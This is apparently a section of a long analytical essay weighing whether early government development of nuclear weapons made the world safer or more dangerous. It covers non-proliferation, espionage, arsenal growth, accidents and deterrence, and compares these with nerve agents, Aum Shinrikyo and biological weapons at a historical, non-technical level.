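### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, nearly twenty years after the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended. By then both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on, and the others promised not to acquire them. The members without weapons accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and could receive help with civilian nuclear power. The nuclear-armed members also promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

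The treaty was weak in its early years, "more signal than barrier" in Robichaud's words. France and China declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. Inspectors could examine only the sites and materials that a country declared. The treaty was also due to last only 25 years, though its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

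Governments strengthened the controls after failures. In 1974, India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. The main exporting countries then agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more access. About 140 countries had accepted it when Robichaud wrote. He still thought a country that cheated carefully and patiently would probably succeed, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members enrich uranium for civilian use.

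In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. About two dozen others keep some of the capacity to build them. He thinks most countries stayed out because their leaders decided that a bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Alliances protected some countries that had no bomb, while export controls, sanctions and the threat of attack made it riskier to develop one. He suggests that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more.

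The American lead in technology helped with some of this, because countries that wanted American reactors or fuel had to accept American conditions. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that American law requires these agreements to include IAEA inspections and physical protection of the material. The buyer also needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or transfer what it receives. A country that had developed the technology later would have had less to offer in return for such promises.

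From the 1950s the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities through its Atoms for Peace programme, partly to gain influence abroad. Robichaud says this sped up the spread of the capacity to make bomb fuel. The United States had the best chance of any government to restrict the technology, but it chose to export some of it and later had to help tighten the rules.

### Sharing methods for preventing accidents

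A government that develops a weapon first may also be the first to learn how to prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion, and it can teach those methods to others. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied US efforts to share nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union (and later Russia) and with China, including efforts that failed. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two countries trusted each other. Complex methods require engineers from both countries to work together closely, which may expose sensitive information. For example, telling a rival that coded locks exist reveals little, but helping to fit one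 to a weapon could reveal how the weapon works or how to defeat the lock.

American cooperation with China on civilian nuclear safety has depended heavily on politics. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was eager to learn and the United States was far ahead. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. A government with an early lead has methods to share, but it may not trust the countries that need them most.

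### Would later control have worked as well?

The main objection is that nuclear controls may have worked only because fissile material is hard to make. Few actors could have built a bomb whatever the rules, so governments might have adopted the same controls later with the same result. The dates partly support this objection. The attempt to corner uranium and the Baruch Plan both came no later than about a year after the first bomb, and neither stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, and stronger export controls came 29 years after it. The 1946 Act came early and lasted, but the government would have owned the plants for some years even without it.

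Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since 1974, even though enrichment became much cheaper from the 1960s. Seven countries obtained them in the 29 years to 1974, counting Israel's undeclared bomb of 1967. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so in the half century since, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The difficulty of making bomb material cannot alone explain this slowdown, because cheaper enrichment should have made the weapons spread faster. But many of the stronger controls date from 1974 or later, so the slowdown is better evidence that controls work than that they have to be early.

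Early government control might have helped more with the centrifuge, which American officials tried to make secret only after Zippe had begun promoting it commercially. If the United States had developed a working centrifuge during the war and kept it secret, Khan might have had nothing to copy. But a method so cheap and easy to hide would probably have spread anyway.

Government archives could help more by showing why Sweden, Canada and Australia considered or pursued a bomb and then stopped. If their leaders stopped because they could not make the material for a bomb, that would support the explanation based on difficulty. If they could have made it but preferred an alliance or did not want to break a norm, politics and controls deserve more of the credit. Robichaud favours politics and controls but says little about whether the controls had to come early.

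The most useful records on companies would be from 1946 to 1964, when American firms could not own fissile material. They might show whether the law deterred any firm that wanted to own it. Since 1964 companies have been able to own it under licence and, as far as anyone knows, none has tried to build a bomb. Full state ownership may therefore have been stricter than necessary once a good licensing system existed. It would also help to study a technology that governments controlled early but that needs no scarce ingredient, because scarcity could not explain any success in controlling it.

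A defender of early control can reply that even late controls needed an authority that already understood the technology well enough to decide which equipment belonged on the trigger list and to recognize a hidden plant. The consultants of 1946 wrote a detailed plan in about two months because Oppenheimer and others had just worked on the bomb. They were still wrong about denatured fuel, and officials with no experience would presumably have made more mistakes.

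This reply shows that regulators need experts, but not that a government has to develop the technology first. The IAEA has never built a bomb, and it became more competent by hiring more professional staff with its members' support. If ICI had built the first reactors, the British government could have hired some of its engineers. The government would have had to compete with ICI for them, and training enough of its own might have taken years. In the nuclear case it would probably have had that time, since even successful bomb projects usually took several years.

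## Did early government development make the world more dangerous?

The argument against early government development starts with the atomic bomb. The US government used it on two cities, failed to keep it from the Soviet Union, and then built thousands more, often in too much secrecy for outsiders to catch mistakes. But some of these harms came from the war, or from a rivalry that would have arisen whoever built the bomb first. A harm counts against early government development only if it probably wouldn't have happened had a government built the bomb later, or had a private actor built it instead.

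### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord puts the death toll in Hiroshima at 70,000 immediately, 140,000 within five months and 200,000 within five years, and the toll in Nagasaki at about 60 percent of Hiroshima's. Other counts for Hiroshima are lower. The blog Isegoria quotes an early report of 66,000 killed. Warbird Forum, a personal website, describes a survey in which the city collected the names of 88,800 people who were in Hiroshima at the start of August and died before the end of the year. The list probably omits families with no survivors to report them, so the true figure is likely higher. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki* (2016) gives 45,000 to 75,000 deaths in that city in the immediate aftermath.

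The lowest figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki add up to about 110,000 deaths, and Ord's figures for the first five months add up to about 224,000. According to Children of the Atomic Bomb's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll*, nobody will ever know the real number because the destruction made orderly counting impossible.

The war explains much of the decision to use the bombs. American aircraft had killed about 100,000 people in one raid on Tokyo in March 1945, and Ord puts civilian deaths from conventional bombing in Japan at 400,000. Many officials also expected an invasion of Japan to kill more people than the bombs would. Ord thinks an invasion looked necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, which they did not need militarily and Japan particularly opposed.

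Some of the pressure to use the bomb came from the programme itself. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Secrecy also narrowed the debate. Bush had told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached the president.

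Without the wartime programmes, the first bomb would probably have come between 1949 and 1959, too late for the war with Japan. It's much less clear that fewer people would have died. The war might have ended through invasion, blockade or a Soviet attack, and the bomb might have first been used in a later conflict, when both sides had one. The physicist Edward Teller suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb would show people how terrible it was and make nuclear peace more likely. Most of the atomic scientists instead expected its use to set a precedent. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which is consistent with Teller's view but doesn't prove it.

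The deaths from the atomic bombings of 1945 are evidence that speeding up the bomb's development did harm, because the bomb arrived during a total war. They are much weaker evidence that harm came from a state developing it before a company did, since a company's main customer would have been the same government.

### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet intelligence was reading about the bomb before the American programme was properly under way. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists were first hearing of it. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, noted that his latest batch of intelligence documents was about 3,000 pages long. Klaus Fuchs, the most valuable spy, moved from the British programme to Los Alamos that August through the alliance that helped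 the United States finish the bomb. By October 1945 Moscow had his detailed description of implosion, the method of setting off plutonium by squeezing it with explosives.

According to Ord, the usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, favours two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it in August 1945. But their wartime programme was too small and too short of uranium to make full use of those 29 months. The design information may have mattered more. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Two years later, in 1951, the Soviet Union tested a better design of its own. It might have finished that design sooner if it had not been copying the American one, so two years is probably an upper limit on the time saved.

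The Smyth Report, published on 12 August 1945, probably helped the Soviet Union very little beyond what its spies had already provided. Groves commissioned it so that scientists leaving the project would know what they could discuss, and so that the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Soviet scientists already knew most of what it contained and used it mainly to check their spies' reports. Without spies, they would have learned much more from it, since it would have told them about plutonium.

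Proof that a bomb was possible was harder to keep secret than any design. The secrecy itself led Soviet scientists to infer that an American project existed, because the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals. Without Hiroshima, a cautious Soviet government might have waited for its own first reactor, which started in December 1946, before paying for full-sized plants. That would have delayed the Soviet program by about sixteen months, and perhaps two years if officials had remained doubtful.

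If these savings add up, the American and British programmes brought the first Soviet test forward by about two to four years. With no outside help, it would then have come between 1951 and 1953 instead of in 1949. But the savings may overlap. Even if the United States had tested a bomb in the desert and never used it, spies at Los Alamos would have reported the success.

A company would probably have leaked at least as much. Ord infers from this history that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose its main ideas to rivals within about two months to two years, and few firms have guarded anything so closely. But one motive for leaking was specific to a government project. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on physicists than money did. Theodore Hall, who gave them a description of the implosion bomb, later said he had feared an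 American monopoly, and he might not have had the same worry about a commercial secret.

### The growth of the arsenals

The United States had fewer than 200 nuclear weapons when its monopoly ended in 1949 and about 18,000 by 1960. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Its estimates for the start of 2026 are below. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

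| Country | Total warheads | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 370 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it grew by about 130 in a year, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of growth. China is adding warheads fastest. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks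 armaments, even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States has now.

No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply, according to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet (*Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). The American government wants any new agreement to include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Садитесь, тройка!*),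 the two countries have no arms control treaties, no unwritten understandings and no talks about new ones for the first time since the 1970s.

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia discussed the problem in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at their first three-way summit. Officials had low hopes of a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that the leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China still wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also in difficulty, since its third review conference in a row ended in May without an agreed document.

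No company would have wanted tens of thousands of warheads, so states are clearly responsible for the size of the arsenals. Rivalry between states explains that size better than governments having developed the bomb first. The American stockpile was small while the United States was the only nuclear power and grew enormously once the Soviet Union also had the bomb. Most of the later reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. If a company had built the first bomb, the American and Soviet governments would presumably have taken over the technology and competed in the same way.

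If the bomb had been developed later, nuclear arsenals might have stayed smaller. They took 41 years to reach their peak, and the Cold War ended only a few years after that. If the bomb had come ten years later and the arsenals had grown at the same pace, the Cold War would have ended while they were still growing. This assumes that the delay wouldn't have changed when the Cold War ended, which nobody can know.

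### Calculations that outsiders could not check

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and Teller led a study of the hydrogen bomb, and Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce higher temperatures than had ever occurred on Earth. He worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen in the sea, fuse and release more heat, spreading the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this.

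Fusion can spread through the air only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the hot air loses energy, mainly as radiation. The physicists repeated the calculation and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion heated it. Teller's first result had come from very cautious assumptions. He and two colleagues wrote up a fuller version of the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test.

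They were right, but Ord objects that nobody outside the project reviewed the work. The people checking it also wanted the bomb to go ahead, and the danger affected every country. He suggests the project could have asked one group to look for the strongest reasons to stop and another to redo the analysis independently. It could have done both in secret.

An argument that a disaster is impossible may itself contain a mistake. With two colleagues, Ord set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The full probability of disaster is

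P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

If the argument is sound, the first term is practically zero, so nearly all the risk comes from the second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the calculation had a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw and, if it did, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the air would burn. The risk would then be 1 in 100,000. The world's population in 1945 was about 2.3 billion, so the expected loss would have been about 23,000 lives.

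The Castle Bravo test showed that serious errors were possible. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, and the bomb produced about three times as much. The designers expected the lithium-6 in its fuel to contribute to the yield and the lithium-7 to add almost nothing, but fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced more fusion fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year.

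Ord takes the 1954 lithium error as a reason to doubt that the 1942 group could have been 99 percent sure of its answer, since the scientists in 1954 had spent longer on the problem and knew more about fusion. The comparison is fair but inexact, because predicting a bomb's yield requires getting many quantities right, whereas answering the ignition question required only an upper limit. Outside reviewers might also have missed the lithium error.

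Wartime secrecy is the main reason nobody outside the Manhattan Project checked the ignition calculation. In peacetime, physicists at several universities would probably have argued about it in the journals, as they did about fission in 1939. A company guarding its designs might have been as secretive as the army, so the harm here comes from developing the bomb in secret and in a hurry. Castle Bravo, nine years after the war, was a product of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

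### Two near misses

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about 3.8 megatons each leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. As one of the bombs fell, it went through most of the steps it would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, and when it reached the ground its firing mechanism sent a signal. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped the bomb from exploding. The other bomb's switch was in the "armed" position when searchers found it, but its parachute had not opened and it had not completed the other steps.

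Parker Jones, a safety specialist at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked as intended, but Jones worried that a short circuit, which is quite likely when an aircraft breaks up, could have armed the bomb.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed it too. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. Officers then checked direct reports from satellites and radar stations, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. Data from a simulated attack had got into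 the live warning system. NORAD later built a separate centre for testing.

It is hard to say how close either incident came to disaster. In 1979 the checks worked, and nobody asked the president for a decision. But the officers had only minutes, and they might have read the screens differently during a crisis. SIPRI estimates that governments still keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

Neither incident depended on the United States having built nuclear weapons first. The B-52 was in the air with live bombs because the air force feared a surprise attack on its bases, and the warning system existed because Soviet missiles could arrive in half an hour. Any two rivals with large nuclear forces would have faced similar risks. Early government development added to the danger mainly by making the period of risk longer.

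### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The United States then helped other countries to obtain research reactors, fuel and training. This help could also aid a weapons programme, as it did in India. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974. India also built a plant to separate plutonium using a chemical process that the United States had published in 1955. India used this training, the plant and a research reactor supplied by Canada to make the explosive for its 1974 nuclear test.

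In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that assistance makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, which tempts leaders who already have a reason to want one.

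Governments already interested in weapons may have sought out civilian help, which could also explain Fuhrmann's correlation. Matthew Kroenig has argued that only sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or separating plutonium, makes much difference. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. A power programme gives a country skills and materials, but it also attracts attention and leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers who can cut it off.

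Fuhrmann studied signed agreements, and Miller studied power programmes. An agreement may cover a research reactor and a few years of training, while a power programme is a large investment that a government does not want to lose. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so its case is consistent with both findings. The evidence suggests that civilian help shortened the route to a bomb for some governments that had other reasons to want one, but seldom made governments want one.

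Companies are unlikely to have been more careful. They would have wanted to export reactors too, and would have had less reason than a government to insist on inspections. But they would probably not have given reactors away to win allies, as the United States did in its competition with the Soviet Union.

### The reply from deterrence

The main defence of the nuclear age is that the great powers have not fought a major war since 1945. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the boldest version of this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He thought that leaders start wars when they expect to win with acceptable losses. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation makes the likely losses unacceptable, and any leader can see this. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive one. Waltz therefore expected the gradual spread of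 nuclear weapons to make war less likely.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that the organisations controlling the weapons do not always behave as a sensible leader would wish. Officers may favour attacking before a rival is ready. They follow routines that fail in unexpected conditions, and they have reasons to hide accidents instead of learning from them. Sagan also doubted that every new nuclear power would have firm civilian control over its armed forces or build weapons that could survive a first strike.

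Goldsboro and the 1979 alarm support Sagan's account of how things go wrong, although Waltz could answer that neither led to a nuclear explosion. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 can also be read both ways. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, and both countries took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons may have kept the fighting short, although they did not prevent it.

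The absence of a great-power war is weaker evidence than it seems. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which was a great-power war if China already counted as a great power. The peace may also have other explanations. Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and general satisfaction with how it had ended, would have kept the great powers from fighting even without the bomb. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, adds that officials neglect the role of luck because they cannot measure it.

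The statistics do not settle the matter either. If the chance of nuclear war is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Two rival states have had the bomb for 77 years. If the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 93 percent. At 1 percent it would have been about 46 percent, and at 2 percent about 21 percent. The peace makes a yearly risk of 5 percent or more hard to believe, but we can barely tell from it whether the world was very safe or moderately lucky. Aaron Clauset, who studied the sizes and dates of wars between states since 1823, estimated in 2018 that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the earlier pattern.

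Even if deterrence did keep the peace, it is a weak argument for an early lead, because it requires at least two countries to have the bomb. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapon to deter an American attack. Deterrence is a better argument for having states rather than private groups own nuclear weapons, since a state has cities and territory to lose.

Because the yearly risk of nuclear war is uncertain, so is the risk added by developing the bomb early. If the wartime programmes brought the bomb forward by 4 to 14 years and each extra year carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, they added a total risk of roughly 4 to 13 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, they added about 1 percent or less. Both figures are probably too high, because the extra years came at the start, when there were few bombs and, until 1949, only one country had them. The calculation also leaves out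 any conventional war that the bomb prevented in those years. Soviet armies greatly outnumbered Western forces in Europe in the late 1940s, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have attacked if the United States had had no bomb.

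## Did governments also come first with chemical, biological and other weapons?

The atomic bomb cost more than almost any company could have paid, and it needed a material that only large industrial plants could make. Most destructive technologies are cheaper, and some have customers other than governments, so states may not have the same advantage in developing them.

The table below gives the first known actor at each of three stages for eight technologies. As before, a company working to a government's orders counts as part of the state, and a university group that chooses its own research counts as private.

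| Technology | Idea | First working device | Production at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Private: Alfred Nobel, 1860s | Private: Nobel, 1867 | Private: Nobel's companies |
| Powered aircraft | Private: many inventors | Private: the Wright brothers, 1903 | State: armies in the First World War |
| Nerve agents | Private: IG Farben, 1936 | State: German army, early 1940s | State: Germany, 1942 |
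| Biological weapons | Unclear: older than modern biology | State: Germany, First World War | State: Japan, 1930s and 1940s |
| Synthetic viruses | Private: university biologists | Private: an American university team, 2002 | No known weapon |
| Public-key cryptography | State: British intelligence, 1970 | State: British intelligence, 1973 | Private: software companies, from the 1980s |
| Cyber weapons | Unclear: academics and the US military both studied break-ins from the late 1960s | Private if slowing computers counts (1988), state if breaking machinery is required (found in 2010) | Both |
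| Nuclear weapons | Private: Leo Szilard, 1933 | State: United States, 1945 | State: United States |

Private actors had the idea first in five of the eight cases, and a state had it first in only one. States more often led at the later stages. They built the first working device in four cases and private actors in three, while the answer for cyber weapons depends on the definition. States led production in four cases and private actors in two. Only nerve agents exactly repeat the nuclear pattern, in which a private person had the idea and a state did everything else. Eight hand-picked cases are too few for statistics, but they do show that the nuclear order is not a general rule.

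Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. It isn't destructive, but it shows that outsiders can misjudge who was first. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret and made little use of them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea in 1976, and a team at MIT published a practical method the next year. Companies then built products on it. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, and before then this table would have listed the case as private at every stage. Intelligence agencies do not announce when they first break into a computer system, so the entry for cyber weapons is the most likely of the others to be wrong for the same reason.

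### Nerve agents

A company made the first nerve agent, a type of poison that stops the body from controlling its muscles, including those it uses to breathe. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at Germany's largest chemical firm, IG Farben, made tabun in December 1936 while looking for better insecticides. Tabun was far too dangerous to sell to farmers, but a German decree of 1935 required companies to report inventions with possible military uses. After IG Farben reported tabun, the army made the research secret and began to pay for it. Schrader's group found sarin, a deadlier agent, in 1938.

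The army paid for a factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, and a subsidiary of IG Farben ran it. It started production in 1942 and made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. Germany never used nerve agents in battle. One reason may be that Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. The Allies had none, and the British learned about tabun only when they captured German shells in April 1945. Germany was several years ahead of every other government because of a company's research on insecticides.

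Something similar happened in Britain after the war. Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at ICI, found a new family of insecticides in the early 1950s. ICI put one on sale in 1954 but soon withdrew it because it was too poisonous. The company had also told the government's chemical weapons establishment at Porton Down about the insecticides. Britain shared the findings with the United States, whose army developed a related agent, VX, and began to mass-produce it in 1961.

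Two companies had therefore discovered nerve agents by accident in less than twenty years, and neither tried to make a weapon, so the discovery evidently didn't require an army. If IG Farben had missed it, some other pesticide maker would probably have found these poisons by the 1950s. Producing the weapon did depend on an army, however. IG Farben had the chemists and could run the factory, but it had no reason to produce thousands of tonnes of a poison that only an army would buy.

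### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

Aum Shinrikyo was the first private group to make and use a nerve agent. It began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who renamed himself Shoko Asahara. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the sect's turn to mass violence to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars but won very few votes. Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse that only his followers would survive, and after the election he decided to start it himself.

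The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, including trained scientists, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. It built a chemical plant to make sarin in military quantities. The plant broke down after an accident in the summer of 1994 and was not operating when the sect carried out its best-known attack.

In June 1994, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were hearing a property case against the sect. Seven people died. On 20 March 1995, with a police raid about to begin, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Tucker (2016) writes in *Toxic Terror* that the subway attack killed a dozen people and injured more than a thousand, and that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more. Bale and Ackerman cite the arms control scholar Jean Pascal Zanders, who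 clarified that private groups had used poisonous chemicals before, but never an actual chemical warfare agent.

Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) puts the cost of the sect's weapons programme at tens of millions of dollars. The two sarin attacks killed about 20 people, so even at the low end the sect spent roughly a million dollars per death. A month after the Tokyo attack, an American with a homemade truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City at a tiny fraction of the cost.

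*Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, a 1996 article, attributes the low toll of the Tokyo attack to poor-quality sarin and a crude release method, and estimates that the attack could otherwise have caused tens of thousands of casualties, including the injured. That estimate assumes that nearly everything would have gone right for the attackers. But the sect was rushing because it knew the police were coming, and a group with more time might have made fewer mistakes.

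The sect's biological programme failed. It worked on two biological agents between 1990 and 1995 and repeatedly tried to release them in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, which interviewed imprisoned members. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of the team's report that biological work depends on practical experience with living organisms, whereas trained chemists can rely much more on written knowledge. The sect's chief biologist did not have the right kind of practical experience for the work.

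Management was as much of a problem as science. Bleek describes leaders with short attention spans who also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines. They repeatedly scaled up production before checking that the product was worth making. Hymans blamed similar management for the failure of many nuclear programmes. Asahara instead attributed the failures to American warnings about bioterrorism, which he decided were a trick to make groups like his waste their money.

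Bleek is not entirely reassured by the failure, because he thinks it owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. It is also a single, very strange case. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after the Tokyo attack, no private group had carried one out, although Islamic State had made mustard gas and used it on a small scale in Iraq and Syria.

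Germany began mass-producing tabun in 1942, and Aum first killed with sarin in 1994, so states led private actors by about half a century. In that time, scientific journals had spread the knowledge and the chemical industry had grown enormously, but Aum's weapon was still of much lower quality than Germany's.

### Biological weapons

The nineteenth-century scientists who worked out how germs cause disease were trying to prevent it. Governments were the first to use these findings for weapons. German agents infected the Allies' horses and mules in the First World War, and Japan experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria from 1932 to 1945 and spread disease among Chinese civilians. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union also had large biological weapons programmes by the middle of the twentieth century.

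These programmes were much cheaper than the Manhattan Project, so cost alone does not explain why states led. A large drug company could probably have paid for one, but drug companies sell treatments, and a weapon that spreads disease has no civilian use. Such a weapon is also hard to aim and may infect the people who release it, which makes it unattractive even to most armed groups.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people.

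In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. This is the clearest case against the idea that government control is safe. The Soviet Union had promised the world that it had no such programme, and it could order its doctors and newspapers to keep quiet, whereas a company could hardly have hidden so many deaths for so long.

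The only deadly biological attack in recent American history also seems to have come from a government laboratory. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI traced the material to the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher there, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the US National Academies reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove it.

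If the FBI was right that a Fort Detrick scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attack was private, since nobody ordered it, but the state had provided his material, training and workplace. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known private attempts of their kind. Aum started without government help and failed, while the 2001 attacker, by the FBI's account, used a government laboratory and succeeded. Fort Detrick's work was defensive, which the 1972 convention allows, so even a state that isn't seeking a weapon can bring one within reach of its employees.

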